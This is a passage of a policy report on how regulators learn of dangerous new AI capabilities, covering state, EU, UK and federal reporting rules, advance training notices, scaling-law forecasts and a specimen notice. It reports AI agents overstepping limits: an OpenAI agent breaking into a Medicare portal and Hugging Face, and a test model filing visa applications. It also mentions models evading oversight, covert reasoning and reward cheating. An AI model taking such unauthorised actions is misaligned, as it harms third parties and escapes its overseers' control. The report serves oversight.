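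The public learns about a model when the developer releases it. By then, a large developer must have published a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments, according to *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026). The substation model's release could come many months after 3 March.

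An employee may be able to report a finding that the company isn't required to report. SB 53 protects California staff who work on risk if they tell the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but an incident doesn't have to have occurred.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and Kodama and Chen say it also requires more detailed frameworks. Otherwise the two laws are much alike. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes RAISE as harmonising directly with California's existing rules. Bloomberg Government, in *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, points out that the act applies only to large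 frontier developers and doesn't address whistleblowers. The shorter deadline makes little difference to the substation case, because there is still no incident to report.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when it enacted SB 315 in 2026. Its most important difference from the California and New York laws is that developers must have a third party evaluate their models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, describes how California and New York each considered this requirement and then removed it. In those states, a developer only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. The Illinois rule makes it more likely that somebody outside the company will see a new capability. However, the evaluator is not a public authority, and the duty to evaluate does not by itself require anyone to tell the state promptly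 about a finding.

Engine, which represents startups, is less happy that the states have converged. It argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a standard designed around the most resource-heavy models still affects the small companies that build on them. That concern is reasonable for frameworks and audits, but it applies much less to a duty to report a dangerous finding, since few startups train models that large.

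### Why the state laws wait for incidents, and what California may change

The case for the current design is that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a dilemma: acting early could entrench ineffective policies, and acting late could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks their claims. AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also supports mandatory transparency as a starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), its study of the three state laws, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

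Both arguments seem right about the starting point. But if the law is meant to produce evidence, it is odd to leave out one of the most useful kinds, a developer's discovery that its model can do something dangerous and new. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say that how the state sorts incoming reports is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages risk for years. A duty to report capabilities would make that sorting harder, because OES would receive more reports and need people who could tell serious ones from trivial ones.

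Another explanation is political. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Its example is the "kill switch" requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047, a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS reported in mid-2026 that support for this requirement had faded.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. On 18 September, California's Governor Newsom issued an executive order convening experts to recommend changes to state law within two months, according to *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026). The experts were asked to consider a kill switch, independent verifiers working inside the companies, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include loss of control "such as the Hugging Face attack".

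The wider definition would fix a problem with SB 53, which counts loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, and an attack on a website may hurt nobody. A company might still have to report such an attack because its model had deceived it, but that depends on what the model did and whether the company was testing for deception at the time. Even the new definition would cover only what a model has done, so it wouldn't cover the substation model, which hasn't done anything yet.

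The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's office, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists these proposals among others:

- baseline safety standards that the state sets, rather than the companies
- independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting
- state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
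- state power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input

Independent testing during training would help most in the substation case. The testers might find the ability in March, or even before the company did. The state would still need a rule on how quickly it must receive the results.

None of these proposals is law yet, and OES probably can't adopt them by itself. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53* (2025), notes that the final law dropped a power for the Attorney General to make rules. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature, so a wider definition of an incident would most likely need a new statute. Newsom has signed two bills that prepare for such changes. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. His September order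 speeds up both.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act comes closer to basing the duty to report on what a model can do. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model reaches "high-impact capabilities", or after the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training passes 10^25 operations. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will pass this threshold.

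The notice must show that the model meets the condition, but a figure for computing power can be enough to do that. The Commission would then learn that a large model exists, but not that it can take over substations.

A company that keeps its model in-house might also argue that it owes no notice yet. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen reproduce, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This argument gets weaker once the company uses the model in its ordinary business or clearly intends to sell it.

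The Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, requires much more detail. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its Safety and Security chapter, which requires them to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. By the time it releases a model, each company must send a report on the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The substation finding would belong in that report.

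Outsiders should see the model somewhat earlier. The Code requires independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. A model with a dangerous new ability presumably wouldn't be exempt. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days, or about a month, to work on a model before release. But this period, like the report, is tied to the release date, so if the company first uses the substation model internally for a year, the evaluators may not see it until the eleventh month.

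The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are short, but they start only after an incident, which is too late for this case. A company has 2 days to tell the AI Office about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (such as somebody using the model to black out a city), 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company would then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of the incident ending.

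The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply. According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, these companies may face more requests, throughout a model's life, for information and for access to test the model. The Commission could therefore learn about the substation ability in April by asking the right question, but without a duty on developers to report findings, it may have no reason to ask.

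The EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law, as CSIS concludes, and the EU's powers to investigate are a considerable advantage. But for a capability that a company finds and keeps in-house, the EU rules differ less from California's in practice than their broader coverage suggests.

The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing. Its AI Security Institute examines models that companies agree to share, sometimes before release, and no UK statute requires developers to report dangerous capabilities. The institute may well learn more than California does from a company that cooperates, but it cannot compel a company to share its models.

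### Federal policy in the United States

A Reuters explainer carried by CNA on 16 September 2026 found no broad US requirement to publicly disclose "alarming new capabilities" that haven't already caused concrete harm, and no general system that requires companies to report dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it.

Some older laws apply to AI companies as they do to others. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about the safety of its products, for instance by hiding known weaknesses. None of these laws would require the company to reveal the substation finding. The Commission's powers could even make it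 safer for a company to publish nothing about a model than to say the model is safe, because that claim could turn out to be false.

The executive branch has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which sets a voluntary standard (Mondaq, *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI*, 2026). Courtney Rozen reported for Reuters that the order directs federal departments to seek agreements with leading developers to test their most capable models for cybersecurity. Agencies would get up to 30 days with a model before the company releases it to organisations outside the government.

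These arrangements may catch more than the statutes do. CSIS lists five companies that have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, test their models before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If one of them had the substation model, federal testers would have a fair chance of finding the ability, since critical infrastructure is an obvious thing to test. But a company can decline without penalty, and the 30 days come before release, when the company may already be using the model internally. If testers needed three weeks to confirm the ability, power companies would have only nine days to protect themselves before the planned release.

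On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The administration took a firmer line in October. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies that reporting and fixing security incidents involving their models is a national security duty and not voluntary, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios account. The account mentions no compliance checks or penalties, so it is unclear what a company would risk by not reporting. It is best to treat the demand as strong political pressure until someone identifies a legal basis for it.

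The same account gives an example of what companies report under that pressure. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, and another in May. The department processed none of them. The report was useful, but it again described something a model had already done.

### Bills that would change the answer

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would any theft of a model's weights.

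The bill also improves on California's wording in several places. The 72 hours would begin when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay than California's "discover". Large developers would send summaries of risk from internal use every three months, as in California, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule. Fines of up to $1 million would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. A company that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

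All of this still depends on incidents and quarterly summaries. The provision most relevant to the substation finding applies only to "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. They would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess their safety practices continuously, including their internal use of models. If "emergent model capabilities" or other new information led the verifier to decide that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the company and the Under Secretary.

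Suppose the verifier hears about the substation finding on 20 March and decides on 27 March that the company's safeguards are no longer adequate. The verifier's report would be due by 3 April, a month after the test and about two months before California's next quarterly summary. The company would then have up to 21 days to respond to the Under Secretary. If the verifier thought the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by 30 March. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

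Of these measures, this one comes closest to a duty to report a new capability, but the company must give the verifier information only "upon request", so the verifier has to know what to request. The seven days also begin only when the verifier decides that the safeguards have become inadequate. If the company guards the substation model well, there may be nothing to report, even though power companies would benefit from an early warning.

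The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year after the first licence to hire a verifier. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days and then issued a licence immediately, that deadline would fall about eighteen months after enactment. The bill would also displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on how well the new office works, and Congress would have to fund the office.

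CNA describes a separate federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Reports would come earlier, when a model misbehaves rather than after someone is hurt. However, a rule about behaviour could miss the most dangerous abilities of a model that follows instructions. For example, a model that takes over a test substation because its developer told it to has not misbehaved. Senators are also considering a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could seek evidence that companies are taking precautions, but companies could wait to be asked.

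Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would require developers to test their models, publish the results and let independent evaluators review the models routinely, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The government could block a release if it determined that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control. Anthropic would have to follow these rules too, but it already does much of this work, so the bill would probably burden it less than a rival that doesn't.

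Compulsory testing would make it harder for a company to avoid finding the substation ability, but publishing the results would eventually reveal it to everyone, including people who might want to attack a substation. This kind of finding would have to be reported confidentially first, to an authority that can warn power companies, and published after those companies have had time to fix the controllers.

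## What to ask before training and how far the answers predict

A duty to report dangerous findings starts only once a developer has a model to test. A regulator that wants more time has to ask for an advance notice, in which the developer describes a training run before it begins. The developer can usually describe the plan well, because it has to secure chips, gather data and choose training tasks ahead of time. It knows much less about what the finished model will be able to do. The notice should cover both the plan and a forecast of the model's capabilities. The regulator should treat the two differently, because an honest developer will often get the forecast wrong but should rarely get the plan wrong.

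### What an advance notice should contain

In the 2023 paper *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that leading AI companies send the British government "training run reports". Each report would give the number of computing operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, how the company connects them, and where they are. It would also describe the model's intended uses, the capability tests the company had run, their results and who took part.

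Companies would send increasingly complete versions of the report before training, during training, before release and after release. Ideally the government would have at least a month before training and another month before release. Mulani and Whittlestone think a policy manager and two experts could run a pilot. They argue that early access to a finished model can't replace these reports, partly because the government would learn some things only after training had ended.

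Before training there are no test results, so the earliest version of such a report would say little about capabilities unless the company also made a forecast. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, adds one. He starts from the commitments that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where they agreed to assess risks before and during training as appropriate, and to share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details they couldn't publish. He suggests that companies report:

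- when training will begin and end
- how many operations it will use
- what the pre-training data contains, such as biological sequences, and how the company guards against tampering with it
- how capable they expect the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how they will watch for new capabilities and risks during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, what powers it and how large it is
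- how they will protect the model and the training process
- who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

Belfield expects the burden to be small because companies will already hold all this information. That seems right for dates and computing, but is less certain for the capability forecast, which is useful only if someone at the company has made a serious one.

Some of the information a company reports before training should stay confidential. Competitors could use dates and computing figures to estimate its costs and release date, and attackers could use details of its security. Belfield proposes that a company state publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details only to the government. A forecast that a model will have a new cyber capability should probably be confidential too.

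Belfield also proposes checking whether training time, computing, dataset size and expected capability are roughly in proportion. If they are, outsiders can have more confidence in each figure. A mismatch gives the regulator a reason to ask questions. Suppose a company plans to use ten times as much computing as it did for its last model but forecasts no improvement. It may have a good explanation, such as an experiment it expects to fail, or it may be understating what it hopes to build.

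A company can defeat this check by making the four figures agree, since it supplies all of them. A regulator needs at least one figure from another source, such as chip delivery records or an electricity contract. Belfield's question about the cluster helps because outsiders can often see a large site's power supply in satellite images.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register with many of the same entries, plus the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and the computing used for retraining and post-training. Developers would register a model before deployment, which is too late for an advance notice. They would also have to review their entries twice a year, and an advance notice needs a similar requirement because training plans change. A sensible rule would require an update within a few days of any major change to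 the data, computing or training tasks.

### Signs that a developer wants to build something new

Two companies could report the same dates, computing and pre-training data yet build very different models. One might spend a third of its reinforcement learning on repairing faulty software, and the other might spend the same share on breaking into simulated company networks. Belfield's list includes questions about the pre-training data but none specifically about these later tasks.

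The notice should therefore list the categories of reinforcement-learning tasks, the share of training each receives, and what earns a high score. Category names alone are rarely enough, since "software security" could mean defence or attack. For any category that involves a dual-use capability (one useful for both legitimate work and serious harm), the regulator could ask for ten sample tasks. These would show what the developer rewards, but not everything the model might learn. Repairing a flaw usually involves finding it first, so training a model only to repair software may also make it better at attacking software.

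Specialised training data can also reveal a developer's aim. Biological sequences (strings of letters representing DNA or proteins) do little to improve a chatbot's conversation, so a developer that includes many of them probably wants a model that can work with biology. A large collection of malicious software or of manuals for industrial controllers would raise similar questions.

A company's internal targets are the most direct evidence of what it plans to build. The proposal to fund the training run probably included them. The regulator should ask for the target scores, along with the scores of the company's current model and the best public system on the same tests. If a target is far above what any public system achieves, the company is planning a novel capability, even if it doesn't call it that.

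Companies' research and assessment teams already often try to identify which planned training runs could produce a big jump in capability, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*. They consider how much computing power the run is expected to use, any major improvements in algorithms, the kinds of input and output the model will handle, and whether the company plans it as a major launch in its most capable series. If the team expects the model to go well beyond the current frontier, it may work through possible threats in advance and recommend changes, including changes to the training data. A regulator could ask for the results, which would take the company little extra work to provide.

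Mulani and Whittlestone also worry that reporting duties could discourage testing, and they suggest assurances about how officials may use the information. Forecasts need the same protection, so any penalty should be for hiding a target, not for missing or exceeding it.

### The US reporting scheme of 2023 and 2024

The United States briefly required companies to report their training plans. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The companies had to describe ongoing and planned training, security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous uses.

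Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. The order gave no reason for making the second threshold a thousand times lower, but presumably its drafters thought a fairly small specialised model could be dangerous in biology.

The department surveyed companies in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would report any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to answer any follow-up. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds,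 and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a very small amount of work compared with training a frontier model.

The quarterly schedule would have worked well for runs planned far ahead. A company that knew on 15 April about a run due to start on 1 September would have reported it four and a half months early. If the department had sent its questions within a week, it would have had answers by 22 May, more than three months before training began. But a company that decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 May could have waited until 15 July to report it, more than ten weeks after training began. A rule meant to guarantee advance notice also needs a minimum notice period, such as the month that Mulani and Whittlestone propose.

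The proposal had other gaps. It required the department to ask about planned activities, security, weights, red-team results and other information about safety or national security. The department could have used the last heading to ask for a forecast of the model's capabilities, but it didn't have to. The proposal also left biological-sequence models to a separate survey. But its definition of training sensibly included reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as pre-training.

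President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The department hadn't issued a final rule by then, so the quarterly system never began operating under the order.

### What scaling laws predict

Belfield's cross-check relies on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as developers add parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

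*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset became, because text is not fully predictable. The other terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Pre-training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

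For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and the formula gives an error of 1.91. If the developer makes both numbers ten times larger, training takes a hundred times as many operations and the error falls to 1.80. This means the typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from about 15% to about 17%.

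Developers can predict a model's final error well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted this error from runs that used no more than one ten-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selected group of programming problems, from runs that used no more than one thousandth.

The formula also explains why the figures for parameters and training tokens in a notice should be in proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the lowest error for a fixed amount of computing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that a developer can move away from the best ratio, but with diminishing returns. Companies often choose to train a smaller model on more data because smaller models are cheaper to run. An unusual ratio is therefore a reason to ask the developer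 about it, but only weak evidence of concealment.

A lower error in predicting the next token harms nobody in itself, so regulators need to know which abilities come with it. A fall from 1.91 to 1.80 could come with a new ability to break into industrial controllers, or only with better grammar. Average error correlates reasonably well with useful performance, as Caputo says, but regulators can't use a correlation across many tasks to predict which particular abilities will appear.

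### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Forecasting would be especially hard if abilities appeared without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores rose sharply.

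*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) provides evidence that strict scoring creates many of these jumps. More than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods that give no partial credit. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when scored by how many digits would have to change to correct each answer.

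A calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the model must get every one right. Its chance of completing the task is its success rate per step raised to the 20th power.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The success rate per step rises gently, but the model goes from almost never completing the task to usually completing it. A regulator who had seen only the overall scores of 1% and 12% might expect about 23% from the next model and be surprised by 36%, then much more surprised by 82%. A regulator who had seen the scores for each step would have had a better chance of predicting both.

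Measuring the steps of a task therefore matters more than deciding whether emergence is "real". Experts can often list the steps of a cyberattack in advance, such as finding a flaw, getting in, gaining wider access and avoiding detection. An advance notice should include the current model's success rate on each step, even if the model has never completed a whole attack. This won't help with an ability that nobody has thought of.

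### How accurate forecasts have been

Researchers can forecast a model's average performance across tasks fairly well, but they are much worse at forecasting its performance on a single task. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), Owen of Epoch AI used the results of smaller models to predict those of models trained with ten times as much computing power. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of difficult tasks and by about 18 points for individual tasks.

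The larger error matters more here, because a regulator usually wants to know about a particular ability. If a developer forecasts that its model will succeed on 40% of attempts to take over an industrial controller, an error of 18 points in either direction gives a range of 22% to 58%. If the threshold for having the capability is 50%, the regulator can't tell from that forecast whether the model will meet it.

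In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data on how performance on practical tasks changes with scale and found a close fit to a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. A developer can therefore predict its model's general error well and still have little idea how the model will do on a given task.

Forecasts of general trends have sometimes done better. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by the start of 2026. The best published scores at that time were about 81%, about 6 points lower. They also predicted that general-purpose agents with little elicitation (work to bring out a model's best performance) would solve only 54%. The two predictions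 differ by 33 points, more than five times the error in the first, so a forecast means little unless the developer says how much elicitation it assumes.

People can also badly underestimate the chance of a striking advance. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The institute reported in 2025 that subject experts had put the chance at 8.6% and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprising result doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless, since unlikely things happen, but regulators would most want to know early about this kind of advance.

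All these outside forecasters lacked information that a developer has, especially the results of small trial runs that use the same data and methods as the planned model. Regulators should ask for those results in the notice, though they won't remove the uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum calls the science of capability prediction "nascent" and says it is challenging to extrapolate a model's final capabilities even from early stages of its own training.

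This affects how companies decide what to test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically skip full capability assessments for models they expect to stay well below the frontier, and the early screening itself counts as evidence of low risk. This saves a lot of work and is reasonable for a model far below the frontier, but for one that is closer, an error of 18 points on a single task could make skipping the assessment a mistake.

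### Why computing and data predict less than they used to

Scaling laws for pre-training leave out what happens afterwards. Caputo argued in January 2025 that rules based on the size of pre-training would become less effective as companies turned to "reasoning" systems, which use more computing when they answer a question. He also discussed the possibility that pre-training was running short of new text. Leading models used around 15 trillion tokens, out of an estimated world stock of about 300 trillion, and researchers disagreed at the time about whether there was a shortage. Either way, if a growing share of a model's ability comes from elsewhere, the pre-training figures will explain less of it.

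A model trained with less computing can still be more capable, as GPT-5 probably shows. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training computing than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found it more worthwhile, for the time being, to put more reinforcement learning into a smaller model. If so, a regulator who ranked the two planned runs by computing would have wrongly expected GPT-4.5 to be more capable. Computing remains worth reporting, since Epoch AI also expected it to grow again in later models.

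Computing used at run time weakens forecasts in a different way, because the developer or user can change it after training. The model that succeeds on 80% of steps completes the 20-step task only 1% of the time. If software lets it notice a failed step and try once more, and the second try is independent of the first, it succeeds on 96% of steps, since it fails only when both tries fail. Its chance of completing the whole task rises to 0.96^20, or about 44%, with the same weights.

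Real models don't always notice their mistakes, and some mistakes can't be undone, so the improvement will often be smaller. Even so, no one could have predicted it from the amount of computing used in training. A developer should therefore forecast performance at several run-time budgets, perhaps $1, $100 and $10,000 per task, and state which tools it assumes the model will have. The highest budget matters because a government or a criminal group might be willing to spend that much.

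The size of the final training run can also leave out the computing used to produce the training data. Caputo describes reports that companies use existing models to generate data for new ones. If a company uses a great deal of computing to produce a small set of excellent examples, the final run may look modest. The notice should cover how much of the data came from other models, which models they were, and how much computing the company used to produce that data.

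Even after these changes, Belfield's cross-check gives a regulator good reason to question a company that plans a huge run but forecasts a trivial improvement. But a small planned run no longer does much to confirm that a modest forecast is right.

### A specimen notice

The notice below is for an invented model, Tern-4, from an invented company, Larkfield.

| Question | Larkfield's answer |
|---|---|
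| Date of notice | 1 February 2027 |
| Pre-training | 1 March to 29 May 2027 (90 days); 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 June to 30 July 2027 (60 days); 1 × 10^25 operations |
| Size | 400 billion parameters |
| Pre-training data | 50 trillion tokens: 68% general text, 30% code, 2% DNA and protein sequences |
| Computing cluster | One site, owned by Larkfield; 40,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second |
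| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Coding 50%, mathematics 20%, "computer operations" 20%, conversation 10% |
| Previous model | Tern-3, pre-trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations |
| Internal target | 70% on Larkfield's network administration test; Tern-3 scores 22%; Larkfield hasn't tested any public system |
| Expected capability | "Incremental improvement on Tern-3"; no risk threshold reached |
| Run-time budget assumed | $1 per task |
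| Monitoring | Automated tests after every tenth of pre-training; none planned during reinforcement learning |
| Security | Independent security review in January 2027; full report attached |
| Outside evaluators | A biology group, from 2 to 20 August; no cyber group |
| Internal use begins | 2 August 2027 |
| Public release | October 2027 |

A reviewer can start by checking Larkfield's arithmetic. Multiplying six operations by 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which matches Larkfield's figure. Large training runs often achieve around 40% of their chips' theoretical speed. At that rate, 40,000 chips would perform about 1.24 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the cluster and the dates are consistent with that figure too.

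The figure for reinforcement learning doesn't fit. At the same rate, the cluster could perform about 8.3 × 10^25 operations in 60 days, roughly eight times what Larkfield declared. The gap may be innocent, since chips often run less efficiently while a model is attempting tasks, and Larkfield may plan to use part of the cluster to serve customers. But if Larkfield intends to use the whole cluster for reinforcement learning, Tern-4 will get far more training in its chosen skills than the company declared. The reviewer should ask how many chips will work on this stage and what the others will be used for.

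The reviewer should query the forecast next. Larkfield plans to use eight times as much pre-training computing as it used for Tern-3 and to raise its score on network administration from 22% to 70%, which few people would call incremental. Someone who can administer a network has many of the skills needed to attack one, and "computer operations" could include either administration or attack. The reviewer should ask for sample tasks, the scoring rules, and Tern-3's success rate on each step of a network attack. Larkfield should also run the administration test on the best public systems, because the reviewer needs their scores to tell whether the target would be a novel capability.

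Biological data makes up only 2% of the total, but that is a trillion tokens. Pre-training on it would take about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, or 24 times the threshold that the 2023 order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That lower threshold would not have applied to Tern-4 because most of its data is text and code. The reviewer should ask why Larkfield wants the sequences, whether they include dangerous viruses, and what would be lost by leaving the viruses out.

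The testing plan also has problems. Larkfield will not test the model during reinforcement learning, when any new cyber skills are most likely to develop, and it has no outside cyber evaluator. Its staff will start using the model on the day the biology group begins work, 18 days before the group finishes. The forecast assumes only $1 per task, so the reviewer should also ask for forecasts at $100 and $10,000.

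Larkfield doesn't have to answer all these questions before it starts. The biological ones are the most urgent, because it is much easier to leave data out before 1 March than to remove what a model has learned from it. The questions about "computer operations" and testing can wait, provided Larkfield answers them before reinforcement learning begins on 1 June. If the reviewer sends all the questions by 8 February and allows two weeks for the biological answers, Larkfield and the reviewer will have those answers by 22 February and a week to discuss the data without delaying the run.

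## Finding new capabilities that nobody has reported

A regulator can question Larkfield's plans because Larkfield sent a notice. Other companies may know about a new capability and not report it, and some capabilities go unnoticed even by the company that built the model. If a company knows about a capability, the regulator has to get existing information from test results, messages and the staff who discussed them. If nobody has noticed the capability, somebody has to search for it in the model itself.

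### The Medicare breach

Both problems arose when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

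OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. For most of that time, apparently, nobody at the company had noticed what the agent had done. The company then knew about the breach for 29 days before it told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by email on 10 September. A faster review of the agent's records could have shortened the first delay, and a reporting deadline could have shortened the second.

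According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies the details, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the company had taken "way too long". A short early warning would have been enough for the agency to start checking the portal. The agency took the portal offline the same day it confirmed the flaw.

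### Reports on internal use

State laws require companies to summarise the risks of using their own models, but let them decide most of what the summary contains. IAPS proposes a fuller report covering two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals one. For each, the company would discuss means (whether the model or person is able to cause harm), motive (whether they are inclined to) and opportunity (whether the company's controls would let them). The table paraphrases the main indicators.

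| Danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | Scores on difficult benchmarks; contribution to the company's own AI research; ability to reason covertly | Behaviour in tests where it appears unmonitored; cheating to earn rewards in training; logged misbehaviour | Uses and permissions; monitoring; security tests |
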